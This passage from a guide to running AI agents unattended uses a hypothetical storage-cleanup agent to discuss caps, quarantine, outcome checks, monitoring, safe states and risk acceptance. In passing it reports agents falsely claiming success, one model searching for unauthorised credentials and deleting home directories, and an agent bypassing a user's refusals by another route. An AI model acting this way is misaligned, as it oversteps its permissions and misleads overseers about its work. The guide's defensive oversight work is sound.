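A safer procedure would copy the files, have a separate program compare the copies with the originals, and delete the originals last. No files would then have been lost when the first step failed. This order protects against any earlier failure that the comparison can detect. It doesn't help if the agent makes perfect copies and then deletes originals that people still need in their original location.

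Gemini CLI couldn't undo the moves when the user asked, because it was still relying on a false record of where the files were. Vanlightly concludes that the mistakes that lead an agent to do damage can also prevent it from repairing the damage, so recovery may need to depend on people or systems outside the agent.

Some actions cannot be undone. Others can be compensated for, as when a refund makes up for some of the harm without restoring what was there before. An operator can group an agent's actions this way and set a different overnight rule for each group.

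| Available remedy | Examples | Overnight rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Moving a file into quarantine, renaming a folder | Allow within the caps |
| Compensation | Buying extra storage, cancelling a supplier's order | Allow up to a small sum |
| Neither | Sending a message, publishing a contract, deleting the only copy of a file | Hold until a person approves |

An email belongs in the last group once somebody has read it, but anyone can cancel it while it waits in an outbox. If the storage agent emails staff about the folders it has cleared, the company can hold those messages until 9 a.m. so that somebody can check them first, and the delay will rarely matter. An agent that answers urgent customer enquiries couldn't wait that long, so its operators would have to restrict what it can write, for example to a few approved replies.

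### Which limits people will keep

Tight limits make agents less useful, and users respond by removing the limits. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's forum, a user accepts the reasons for separate databases but finds the separation "a little annoying" and asks how to go back. One reply suggests connecting the live app to the development database, which would remove the protection that Replit introduced after Lemkin's loss. OpenAI gave the cloud version of Codex no network access at first, but later let users choose which sites to allow for each project, partly because agents needed to install missing software. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 deleted some users' home directories, most commonly when those users had turned off the sandbox.

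The objection is right about limits that interrupt ordinary work. Suppose the storage company had set its per-run cap at 50 files and 20 legitimate runs reached it every night. If each approval took five minutes, staff would spend 100 minutes every morning approving deletions. They would probably soon approve them without looking or raise the cap to 50,000. A cap of 500 allows more deletions, but no legitimate run on record would have reached it, so nobody has a reason to remove it.

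The objection is much weaker against delayed deletion, version history and outside backups. These don't block any of the agent's actions, so it works as before, and the company pays mainly for storage and an occasional restore test. It makes sense to add these limits first. Caps set well above the ordinary volume are only slightly more of a burden, and separate credentials mostly take time to set up.

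Sandboxes and separate test systems usually disrupt an agent's normal work more than other limits do. But they can prevent an agent from sending confidential data outside the company, which no backup can undo. A company whose agent only tidies files could reasonably begin with the less disruptive limits. If the agent can also read customer records and send messages, the company should use the stricter limits, despite the inconvenience, before leaving it alone overnight.

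## Detecting and stopping failures when no one is watching

The storage company's caps and quarantine limit how much a failure can destroy in one night, but they don't alert anyone to it. If a fault moves wanted files into quarantine every night and nobody notices for 30 days, the company starts losing files permanently. It needs checks that reveal a failure while the damage is still reversible, and a way to stop the agent before anyone arrives at work.

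### Why alarms built from past failures miss new ones

An alarm usually checks for a sign that accompanied an earlier failure, such as a particular error message or a deletion in a folder called "old". A new kind of failure won't necessarily produce the same sign.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 15 incidents in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 software tests and 827 routine checks. The checks in place before each incident would have fully prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check the aspect of the system that failed. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the incidents.

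A person reading the system's output noticed about 70% of the 22 incidents in the study. The study covers one system, which Wu designed and operates, and includes only failures that the automatic checks missed, so it can't show how many others those checks caught. But a check written after an incident will nearly always work better on that incident than on the next one.

General monitoring sometimes finds failures that specific checks miss. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute discovered an incident during one of its evaluations through general security monitoring rather than the evaluation's own checks, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

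Some failures involve no suspicious action. Most of the failures studied in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) were omissions, in which the agent stopped before finishing its task. An alarm for dangerous commands would not detect such omissions.

### Checking outcomes

An outcome check compares the result of the work with what it should be, regardless of how the agent produced it. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had AI models write programs for five kinds of task, including arcade games, a simulated web service and AppWorld, a collection of simulated personal apps. They asked the models to include checks on whatever each program relied on. They then changed the environment and counted a program as failing if its score fell below half of the original.

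The checks that Codex wrote missed 52% to 89% of the failures in four of the five domains. In three of those four, a one-line rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number missed 7% to 9%.

In one game, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers. A program checked that the number of divers on board rose by one whenever the submarine reached a diver. When the experimenters made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the program had nothing to check, and no alarm went off as rescues fell to zero.

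When Cao and colleagues told Codex that a broken check was the only thing that would call it back, its checks missed 6% of failures in that game, down from 69%, and none in AppWorld, down from 95%. With the same explanation, three open models' checks still missed 84% to 100% of failures in AppWorld. The percentages are rough because a handful of changes caused most of the failures in the game. Even so, an operator who has an agent write its own monitors should explain to it what the monitors are for and then test them.

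The most general outcome check for the storage agent uses a quantity that should stay constant. Moving a file into quarantine doesn't change the total number of files in the live folders and quarantine together. Suppose that total was 1,000,000 yesterday. Since then, according to the storage provider's log, staff have added 3,200 files and deleted 300, and the deletion service has permanently removed 3,900 old ones from quarantine. The total should now be

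1,000,000 + 3,200 − 300 − 3,900 = 999,000

If a count finds 998,500 files, 500 were lost some other way. The count would reveal the loss whether the agent followed a link, shortened a retention period or did something nobody has imagined. Overwriting a file doesn't change the count, so the company should also check that the contents haven't changed in a sample of files that nobody has edited.

An expected range can reveal a fault too small to reach a cap. Suppose the agent usually quarantines 4,000 files a night, with a standard deviation of 300, and the company sets an alarm at 4,900, three standard deviations above the average. If the totals followed a bell curve, the alarm would go off falsely about once in 740 nights. False alarms would probably be more frequent in practice, because real totals are likely to be extreme more often, for example at month-ends. The fault that adds 1,000 wrong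 deletions a night never reaches the nightly cap, but it would set off this alarm on about 63% of nights, with a 95% chance of at least one alarm within three nights. The range also needs a lower limit, because a total of 200 may mean that the agent couldn't read most of its folders.

A program can also use normal runs to learn what to expect. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes checks on how a tool call relates to its result. The checks come from successful runs or from the tools' published formats, and they catch some results that are in the right format but can't be true. Detection was worse for kinds of relation the system hadn't learned, so the checks still depend partly on past experience.

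An outcome check works only if the system can observe the outcome overnight, and it can't observe whether staff will want a file later. The company can instead check something related, such as how many of the quarantined files somebody had opened in the previous month, and later count how many files staff ask to have back.

### Comparing the agent's report with the result

An agent's own report is a poor check on whether it completed its task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls it false success when an agent claims to have finished but the system's records contradict it. On AppWorld, false success accounted for 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly stated when they were done.

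The rate of false success claims varies a great deal with the set-up. In robot tasks from *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of the episodes it failed, and Codex in 70.9%. *CodeActionBench* (2026), also about robots, required agents to end by stating whether they had succeeded. In three set-ups, agents wrongly claimed success in 15% to 34% of failed attempts. Even 15% is too high for a company that relies only on a morning report to learn what happened overnight.

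A model can produce a convincing report from an error. In Wu's system, error messages ended up in a file that a job read to get summaries of notes. The model turned them into a confidently worded analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest.

The company could have a second model review each report, but that model should check the files and not the agent's account of its work. In RUIBench, a fresh judge given only the final images recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, although the agents had received the same images. By contrast, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that AI judges tended to take a long, complicated series of actions as evidence of success.

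Most of the comparison between an agent's report and what happened doesn't need a model. If the agent reports moving 140 files, a separate program can check that number against the storage provider's records. Agents sometimes leave obstacles out of their reports, so the program can also compare the number of refusals in the deletion service's log with the number in the report.

### Signals whose absence raises an alarm

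A night without alarms may mean either that nothing went wrong or that the monitor has stopped. In Wu's system, a monitoring program crashed and stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. Separately, 67 checks ran empty code for months and passed every time. Wu found them only after deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught and seeing no alarm.

One remedy is a heartbeat, a signal that a healthy program sends at regular intervals. A second program sends an alert if the signal doesn't arrive. The second program has to keep running, and its alerts have to get through, when the first program is down. During a nine-hour outage of Wu's system, a quiet-hours filter suppressed the alerts, another program only wrote a warning to a log, and a restart script reported success without checking that anything had restarted.

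A missing signal should stop the storage agent as well as alert somebody. The company could give the agent permission to move files for 30 minutes at a time and have the checking program renew it after each successful round of checks. If the checking program crashes, the permission expires and the agent can't move any more files. Renewal should require a completed count of files, since a stuck program may still send a message that it is running.

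### False alarms

Suppose a check on individual runs is wrong 1% of the time. At 500 runs a night, it raises about five false alarms. If the agent fails once in 10,000 runs, as the Good–Turing estimate suggested, the company will see about 100 false alarms and one real failure every twenty nights. Staff would soon stop acting on the alarms, just as Knight Capital's staff failed to act on their 97 emails.

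The company could require two checks to agree before flagging a failure. If each check raises a false alarm on 1% of runs and their errors are independent, both will do so on one run in 10,000, or about once every twenty nights. But if each catches 90% of real failures, the pair will catch only 81%, again assuming independence. The errors may not be independent, because one oddly organised folder can confuse both checks.

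A check on the whole night raises far fewer false alarms because it runs only once. With the same 1% error rate, it raises one every 100 nights on average. But it can detect only failures large enough to change the night's totals, so the company needs both kinds of check.

An alarm should normally stop only the work its check covers. Each run has a 1% chance of a false alarm, so if any alarm on a single run shut the agent down for the night, the agent would have a 0.7% chance (0.99^500) of finishing all 500 runs. An alarm on one run should stop only that run, which leaves about five folders to wait until morning. An alarm on the night's totals should stop everything, and so should an unusual number of alarms on single runs. If false alarms are independent and average five a night, twelve or more will occur by chance on fewer than one night in 150, so twelve probably means that many runs share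 a problem.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm each one does. Cao and colleagues also tested a broad monitor that learned the normal range of many recorded quantities. In the two games and the web service, it missed at most 18% of failures, but it raised an alarm in 52% to 69% of the cases where the program still worked despite a change. In simulated ten-day runs of the web service, it remained more useful than the programs' own checks until each call for help did as much harm as losing 3.7 days of work. Delaying a file cleanup does very little harm, so the storage company can use a sensitive monitor.

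### Detection, diagnosis and stopping

A failure lasts as long as it takes to detect, diagnose and stop it. Detection ends with an alarm, diagnosis ends when somebody knows enough to act, and stopping ends when the harm does. In Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025, a harmful change went out at 08:47, and automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50 (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back by 09:12. Detection took three minutes, diagnosis and the decision to act took 21, and the reversal took one.

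Diagnosis can take much longer. In Cloudflare's November outage, engineers needed about two hours to become confident of the cause. Diagnosis is also the hardest part to do automatically at night, but the agent can be stopped before it is complete. At 50 files a minute, with no caps, the storage company would lose 1,250 files under the December timings. If the alarm itself stopped the agent within a minute, the company would lose 200 files, and diagnosis could wait until morning without losing any more.

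The control that stops the agent should be outside the agent, for example in the deletion service, which can refuse every further request. An automatic system can also save the logs, current settings and software versions for diagnosis before anything overwrites them.

A model may also be able to repair failures that raise no alarm. When Cao and colleagues called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of the 77 such failures in one game, all 37 in the web service and all 55 in AppWorld. Two weaker models repaired few failures in the web service. These programs ran in simulations, where a bad repair did no damage. At the storage company, a repair installed at 3 a.m. would be a new version with no track record, so the model should draft the repair and let a person decide whether to install it.

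Faster detection would probably help more than better repair. Cao and colleagues calculated how much work the failing programs would complete over ten days, as a share of what they would have done undisturbed. Replacing the programs' own checks with the broad monitor raised this share by 35 percentage points in one game and 28 in the web service. Keeping the poor checks but assuming perfect repairs raised it by only 1 and 3 percentage points, respectively. Wu similarly found that silent failures took ten to a hundred times as long to detect as to repair.

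An operator may find little about stopping in an agent's public documents. Shi and DiFranzo's August 2026 audit of 63 documents found clear descriptions of monitoring traces in 37, but of checkpoints in only 6 and recovery in only 2. Most of the other documents mentioned checkpoints or recovery without enough detail to show how they worked. The audit also found clear descriptions of tool access in 40 documents, but of independent checks on results in only 4.

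The sample isn't representative. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with enough technical detail to analyse, and 46 of the 63 were research papers, which often have no reason to describe recovery. English-language sources and coding agents were prominent. The counts therefore don't measure how many deployed agents have these controls, but they suggest that an operator will often have to ask the supplier or test the agent to find out what happens when it stops halfway.

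### Choosing a safe state

Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause harm. Suppose the storage agent is moving 1,000 invoices from a folder into quarantine when an alarm stops it after 600. At 6 a.m. another program adds up the 400 invoices left in the folder and sends the wrong total to the accountants. If the agent had finished the move, the error would have been obvious because the folder would have been empty.

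A safe state is one the system can stay in without causing harm until a person attends to it. The company has to choose a safe state for each kind of task and for each point at which the task might stop.

| Interrupted task | Harm if the agent simply stops | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a folder into quarantine | Other programs read an incomplete folder | All files back in their original places |
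| Copying files to cheaper storage and then removing the originals | Some files exist in only one of the two places | Every original kept or restored, along with any finished copies |
| Renaming a folder and updating the list of folders in use | Other programs look for a name that no longer exists | Old name and old list restored |
| Emailing 40 people about cleared folders | Some people know and others don't | Remaining emails held until morning |

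The agent shouldn't be responsible for reaching the safe state, because the alarm gives the company a reason to distrust it. The deletion service can instead use its own log to move the 600 invoices back. Repeating the whole task may do further damage, for instance by sending the same email twice, so Shi and DiFranzo don't count a retry as recovery. The safe state also has to last as long as people may be away, which could be a three-day weekend.

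Designing tasks with fewer dangerous halfway points is even better. If the storage system can move the whole folder in one indivisible operation, there is no moment when 400 invoices remain.

For some systems, stopping is more dangerous than continuing. If Cloudflare's software refuses requests when a settings file is faulty, its customers' websites go offline. After its late-2025 outages, the company was changing such software to fall back to a known good state or let traffic through without scoring it. Unscored traffic will include some attacks, and Cloudflare expects to let customers of some services choose whether to block or allow it. For the storage agent, stopping is safer, because leaving a folder uncleaned overnight harms nobody.

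### The loss of Hitomi

A well-chosen safe state is useless if the system can't reach it. Japan's X-ray astronomy satellite Hitomi broke apart on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch, because its recovery mode made it spin faster. The Japanese space agency's *Hitomi Experience Report* (JAXA, 2016) traces the mistake to settings that staff had sent a month earlier.

Hitomi normally turned by changing the speed of internal wheels and used its thrusters for recovery. In late February it extended a long structure carrying instruments, which changed how its mass was distributed, so staff calculated new thruster settings. One software tool produced some negative numbers, which the operator had to enter into a second tool as positive ones. The operator had used both tools before but was new to this job and didn't know about the conversion, and there was no manual. The operator asked a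 colleague to run a simulation but didn't explain that the new settings needed checking. Nobody checked them, and JAXA sent them to the satellite on 28 February without confirming that anyone had. The mistake had no effect for 27 days, while the wheels turned the satellite.

Early on 26 March, a camera that tracked stars briefly stopped supplying data just as the satellite's software was using it to correct an estimate. As a result, the software wrongly estimated that the satellite was rotating at 21.7 degrees an hour. It used the wheels to cancel this nonexistent rotation, which made the satellite start rotating. The camera's later readings were correct, but the software rejected them because they differed from its estimate by more than one degree.

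Hitomi also had a sensor that could detect the Sun. The designers had left it out of the fault detection because its field of view was narrower than the range of normal positions, and they didn't want needless safe modes to interrupt observations. The fault detection relied on the software's own estimate instead, so it had no independent way to detect an error in that estimate.

At 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52, ground stations received data showing that the satellite had the wrong orientation and unexpected temperatures. Those contacts were planned only for measuring the satellite's distance, and nobody checked its condition. Soon after the last contact, the wheels reached their limit and the satellite switched to its thrusters.

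In this recovery mode, the satellite should have stopped rotating, found the Sun, turned its solar panels towards it and waited for commands. Because the settings had the wrong signs, the thrusters sped up the rotation instead. JAXA estimates that the satellite broke up at about 10:37.

The original fault made Hitomi rotate about once every 17 hours. The solar panels would break off at a rotation speed of roughly 150 degrees a second, about 25,000 times as fast. Without the faulty recovery settings, the satellite would have lost power and observing time but could probably have survived. JAXA's lessons for other missions include using independent sensors to detect a wrong orientation and always testing unverified settings in a simulator before sending them.

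### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare's December outage also began with protective work. Its engineers were increasing how much of each web request the company's firewall could inspect, to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. While gradually releasing this change, they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they turned it off.

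To turn off the testing tool, Cloudflare used a killswitch it had built to disable misbehaving firewall rules quickly. It followed the standard procedure, and the switch had worked several times before. But the tool ran through a rule with the action "execute", which starts another set of rules, and nobody had used the switch on that type of rule.

The switch correctly skipped the rule. Later code was written as if every "execute" rule would have a result, and it failed when this one had none. That mistake had gone unnoticed for many years. Visitors to the affected customers' websites got error pages. These customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled.

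The killswitch also sent its change to the whole network within seconds. That speed is useful when a rule is blocking real customers, but turning off an idle testing tool could have waited an hour. A gradual release would probably have exposed the error on a few servers. Operators should keep the fast route for emergencies and release routine changes gradually, even if the fast route is more convenient.

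None of this is a reason to remove emergency switches. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) argues that every system eventually behaves in ways its operators didn't expect, and that the operators then need a way to change its behaviour while it runs.

### Testing fallback paths after each change

A fallback path is what a system does when its normal method fails, such as Hitomi's thruster mode or the storage company's procedure for returning files from quarantine. It rarely runs, so ordinary work provides almost no evidence about whether it works. At the storage company, somebody will notice the next morning if a change breaks normal deletion, but a change that breaks the return of half-moved files may go unnoticed until the company needs to return some.

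Suppose each change has a 1% chance of breaking the fallback and the operator makes 50 changes between emergencies. The chance that the fallback is broken when needed is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. If the operator tests it after every change and each test catches 90% of such faults, the chance falls to 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. Operators should therefore test fallback paths after each change, including changes that seem unrelated.

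Hitomi's operators changed the fallback and didn't test it. Cloudflare's case is less straightforward, because the switch and the faulty code were both old. But either the switch or the "execute" rule must have been added second, and the two should have been tested together then. A test that used the switch only on ordinary rules would have passed, so the test has to cover every type of object or task on which somebody might use the fallback.

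For the storage agent, engineers can start each kind of job in a sandbox and trigger an alarm near the beginning, in the middle and near the end. They should use the settings and permissions the agent will have that night, since a simulation of Hitomi with the old thruster values would have shown nothing wrong. After each alarm, a program checks that the agent can't move another file, that the folder is in its planned safe state and that a message has reached somebody's phone. Five kinds of job require 15 tests, which take half an hour if each lasts two minutes. The company can therefore run them all after an update, before the agent starts work that night.

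## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

The storage agent can still fail even if its caps work, its quarantined files can be restored and its fallback tests pass. Someone therefore has to decide whether the company will accept the remaining risk or keep the agent off overnight.

The person deciding whether to accept the remaining risk needs to know what the company could lose, who would bear the loss, how likely it is, how uncertain the estimate is, and what it would cost to reduce the risk further. The company also has to settle who may make that decision. An engineer can estimate how many of the accountants' files the agent will destroy in a year, but that doesn't entitle the engineer to accept the loss on the accountants' behalf. Someone responsible for the files should decide, preferably not the person who most wants the agent running again.

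### Three tests that can disagree

British safety law requires employers to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In a 1949 case about a miner killed when an underground roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An ordinary cost–benefit test would let the employer stop sooner, once the next precaution costs more than it saves.

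A company can set a fixed limit on the loss it will accept, however much prevention costs. It can also require the unattended system to be no worse than the supervised or manual alternative.

These tests can give different answers for the storage agent. The new numbers are invented too. At the estimated rate of one failure in 10,000 runs, the agent has about 18 faulty runs a year. With the 500-file cap and the 30-day quarantine, each faulty run permanently destroys 25 files, or 450 a year. If a file costs $20 to recreate, that is $9,000 a year. Keeping every file in quarantine for a year would cost another $16,080 annually and save 360 of the 450 files, worth $7,200.

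The company has set a limit of 500 lost files a year. Before it had an agent, staff cleaned up by hand and permanently lost about 600 a year. A night supervisor would catch nine in ten faulty runs early enough to restore everything, which would reduce the loss to 45 a year.

| Test | Figures | Unattended running with a 30-day quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost–benefit | $16,080 to prevent $7,200 of losses | Acceptable |
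| ALARP | The same, a ratio of 2.2 | Probably not acceptable yet |
| Fixed limit, best estimate | 450 files against 500 | Acceptable |
| Fixed limit, 95% upper bound after six clean nights | About 4,600 files against 500 | Not acceptable |
| Comparison with manual work | 450 files against 600 | Acceptable |
| Comparison with a supervised agent | 450 files against 45 | Not acceptable |

Someone who wants to resume can always find a row that agrees, so the company should choose its tests before it sees the figures.

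The company could resolve the disagreement over the quarantine by keeping only finance and legal files for a year. If these make up a tenth of the data, this would cost about $1,600 and might save 180 files, worth $3,600, which passes both cost tests. Extending the longer quarantine to the remaining files would cost four times what it saved. British law sets no fixed ratio of cost to benefit, but the company could reasonably decide against the extension for office files that somebody can recreate.

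This measure also makes the fixed limit easier to meet. It reduces the permanent loss in a faulty run from 25 files to 15, so the company would need 33 clean nights instead of 55 to bring the upper bound within that limit.

The company should compare running the agent unattended with what it would actually do instead. A night supervisor at $25 an hour would cost $73,000 a year and prevent the loss of at most $8,100 worth of files. If the company would never pay for one, the realistic alternative is manual work, which does worse than the agent.

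All of this depends on the $20 average. If one of the 450 files is the only copy of a contract worth $200,000, that average is far too low. The company should deny the agent access to such files, because a better estimate of the average won't protect them.

### Medical devices and vehicles

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to write down their own criteria for acceptable risk before they evaluate a device. The standard doesn't set an acceptable level itself. Manufacturers then reduce each risk, preferably by changing the design and only as a last resort by warning users. If a risk still doesn't meet the criteria and further reduction isn't practicable, the manufacturer may try to show that the medical benefit outweighs the risk.

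After judging the individual risks, the manufacturer has to judge the overall residual risk. A manufacturer that approves hazards one at a time may never notice how large the combined risk is. For example, ten independent hazards that each have a 1% chance of destroying a department's records in a year have a combined chance of almost 10%.

ISO 21448 covers harm that road vehicles cause when nothing has malfunctioned, for example when a driver-assistance system misreads an unusual scene. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by changing the system or restricting where it operates. They look for unknown ones through varied tests and real driving until they can argue that the risk from any they haven't found is low enough.

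This fits agents well, since they can do harm without malfunctioning. After the repair, the folder called "old" is a known scenario that should no longer be hazardous. Deciding whether to accept the remaining risk also requires a separate argument about undiscovered scenarios, based on the running record, the replay tests and the limits on damage.

### The EU AI Act

*Article 9* of the EU AI Act, published on the European Commission's website, requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". Providers are the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name. They must also test the systems against measures and probability thresholds they have set in advance.

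The Act doesn't define "acceptable". An early draft required providers to reduce risks as far as possible, while the final text requires them to do so as far as is technically feasible through design and development. Legal scholars disagree about how far a provider may weigh cost against safety.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, to a degree that matches its risks and autonomy. As appropriate, they must also be able to halt it in a safe state. The text doesn't explicitly require continuous monitoring, but a provider would struggle to defend a system that nobody could stop until morning.

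Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, also have duties under Article 26 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes an uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

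None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which the National Law Review says include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

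FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also lists August 2030 as a date for certain systems intended for public authorities. An agent that tidies folders almost certainly isn't high-risk under the Act, but one that ranks job applicants overnight probably is.

### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published more specific advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which reached version 1.5 in May. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

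Under the framework, organisations decide whether the residual risk is tolerable, but it gives no numerical threshold. It lists factors that make a failure worse, such as access to sensitive data and irreversible actions, and factors that make one more likely, such as complex tasks and freedom to plan. It recommends limits enforced by the system over instructions in a prompt. A person should approve irreversible or high-stakes actions, and the system should refuse them by default if its supervisors are unreachable. An agent running overnight with no reachable supervisor would therefore refuse all such actions until morning.

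IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. Yet it advises against leaving OpenClaw unsupervised for long periods. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people control through chat apps. It came with few security controls, so this advice may not apply to a tightly restricted agent.

In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, which automates business software, scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval before anything changes. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Even in the most automated group, the requester confirms the agent's proposal,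 so the case supports sorting work by risk but isn't evidence that running unattended is safe.

Regulators elsewhere are also publishing guidance. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* mentions the data protection authorities of France, Britain and Spain.

### Does a person need to approve each step?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people grow as users give up control. Errors compound over many steps, an attacker can hijack an agent that holds private data, and misplaced trust makes both worse. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

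They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. The storage agent runs with nobody watching, but it doesn't meet this definition if it can only send requests to a deletion service. A coding agent with full access to a computer does, even if its user is sitting in front of it.

They based their case on product descriptions, earlier research and an analysis of how autonomy affects values such as safety and privacy. They didn't measure harm at different levels of autonomy, and incident counts can't yet provide that measurement. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol searched for credentials that nobody had authorised it to use, which is close to what they warned about.

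The opposing argument is that constant approval turns into a habit and that engineered limits protect better. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 file-damage reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request for approval didn't show what the command would do, for example because it named a script but not the script's contents. (Some reports involved both.)

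*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners handle permissions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep work going rather than growing trust. Refusing requests doesn't always stop the agent. One interviewee refused several, and the agent continued by another route.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2025 paper, makes many of the same arguments. It argues that overseeing an AI system wears down the attention and skill that oversight needs. Much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation, chatbots and users' own reports, so the size of the effect for agents is uncertain. The paper does not conclude that people should stop overseeing agents. It proposes saving human attention for decisions that need judgement, and testing that attention by planting known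 errors in the agent's work. If the storage company's reviewers miss three of ten planted errors, the company should assume that they miss a similar share of real ones.

There is some evidence that experience helps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted their agents more often. However, users cannot interrupt an agent while they are asleep.

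Requiring approval for every run would be a poor safeguard for the storage agent. If one run in 10,000 fails, a reviewer would see only one bad request in 10,000. At ten seconds each, a night's 500 requests would take 83 minutes, and the reviewer would be tempted to approve them without reading. A cap and a quarantine work equally well on every run because they don't depend on a reviewer's attention.

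Engineered limits work only against losses that somebody has described, and weak human review doesn't make an unrestricted agent any safer. If an agent can run arbitrary code, use the internet and find passwords, nobody can list everything it might do. The case against full autonomy is strongest for such an agent, and the company should either restrict it or not run it unattended. If an agent can take only a few actions, most of them reversible, it is better to set limits and have a person approve the rare irreversible step.

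### People who never agreed to the risk

The cost calculation for the quarantine counted only what the company would pay. If the agent deletes an old payroll record that a former employee needs to prove a pension entitlement, the company may lose nothing, and the calculation would then put the harm at zero. Similarly, when PocketOS lost its database, the loss affected people renting cars, who weren't its direct customers.

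Shi and DiFranzo point out that the person who gives an agent permission may not be the person who needs a remedy. Effects on third parties were clear in 30 of the 63 documents they audited, but only one clearly described a way to challenge an action and have somebody review it. That document concerned AI design in general, not a particular agent.

The company can't ask every former employee for consent, but it can include their losses in its estimate, measured by the harm to them. It can also prevent the agent from accessing their records, tell people when an agent has destroyed something of theirs, and name somebody who can correct the mistake. If the possible harm to outsiders is serious and irreparable, a saving for the company is a poor reason to accept the risk.

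Insurance doesn't much change whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It can pay some of the company's costs after a loss, but it doesn't make the loss less likely or bring back a deleted record. If a policy pays up to $100,000 after the company has covered the first $10,000, a $150,000 loss still costs the company $50,000. The insurer may also refuse to pay if the policy excludes the event, or if the company claimed to have working safeguards that weren't working.

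Contracts can require a supplier to share the cost, though suppliers often limit their liability to an amount based on their fees. IMDA advises organisations to cover security, performance and data protection in their contracts, and to reconsider the deployment where gaps remain. A contract between the company and its supplier generally can't take away the former employee's legal rights, because the employee never signed it.

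### When to refuse

The company should keep the agent off overnight, whatever its average loss, if any of these is true:

- One action could cause a loss that the company or somebody else couldn't recover from, and only an instruction to the model prevents it.
- Nobody has reproduced the original failure, and no independent barrier would contain a repeat.
- The agent may be able to reach credentials that nobody has checked.
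- No tested mechanism can stop the agent and leave its work in a safe state until somebody arrives.
- A failure could seriously harm people who would have no way to find out about it or get it corrected.
- Nobody who answers for the files will sign.

Some work can continue after a refusal. The agent can read folders overnight and list the files it would remove, and staff can approve the list in the morning.

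### The acceptance record

A written record prevents a decision about one agent under one set of conditions from becoming permanent permission. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) propose a similar "operational assurance contract" for agents that operate networks and cloud services. It ties each level of autonomy to permitted tools, required evidence, independent checks, budgets, rollback duties and audits. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less for agents that make changes. An agent with more authority should therefore need a record backed by stronger evidence.

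For the storage agent, one page is enough.

| Entry | Storage agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted work | Quarantine files in listed folders, at most 500 per run and 6,000 per night |
| Forbidden work | Permanent deletion, messages, contracts, records that outsiders depend on |
| Who could lose what | Staff could lose working files, and the company would pay to recreate them |
| Expected permanent loss | 270 files a year, or about 410 at the 95% upper bound after 40 clean nights |
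| Limit, set before testing | 500 files a year |
| Reduction considered and declined | One-year quarantine for all files, at four times the value it would save |
| Assumptions | Complete folder list, working restore, no unchecked credentials, staff notice most losses within 30 days |
| Owner | Head of operations, with the agreement of finance and legal |
| Expiry | 90 days after signature |
| Changes that cancel it | New model, instructions, tools, permissions or folders, a storage interface update, a failed assumption check, a novel failure, or the owner's departure |
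| After expiry or cancellation | The agent may list files but not move them |

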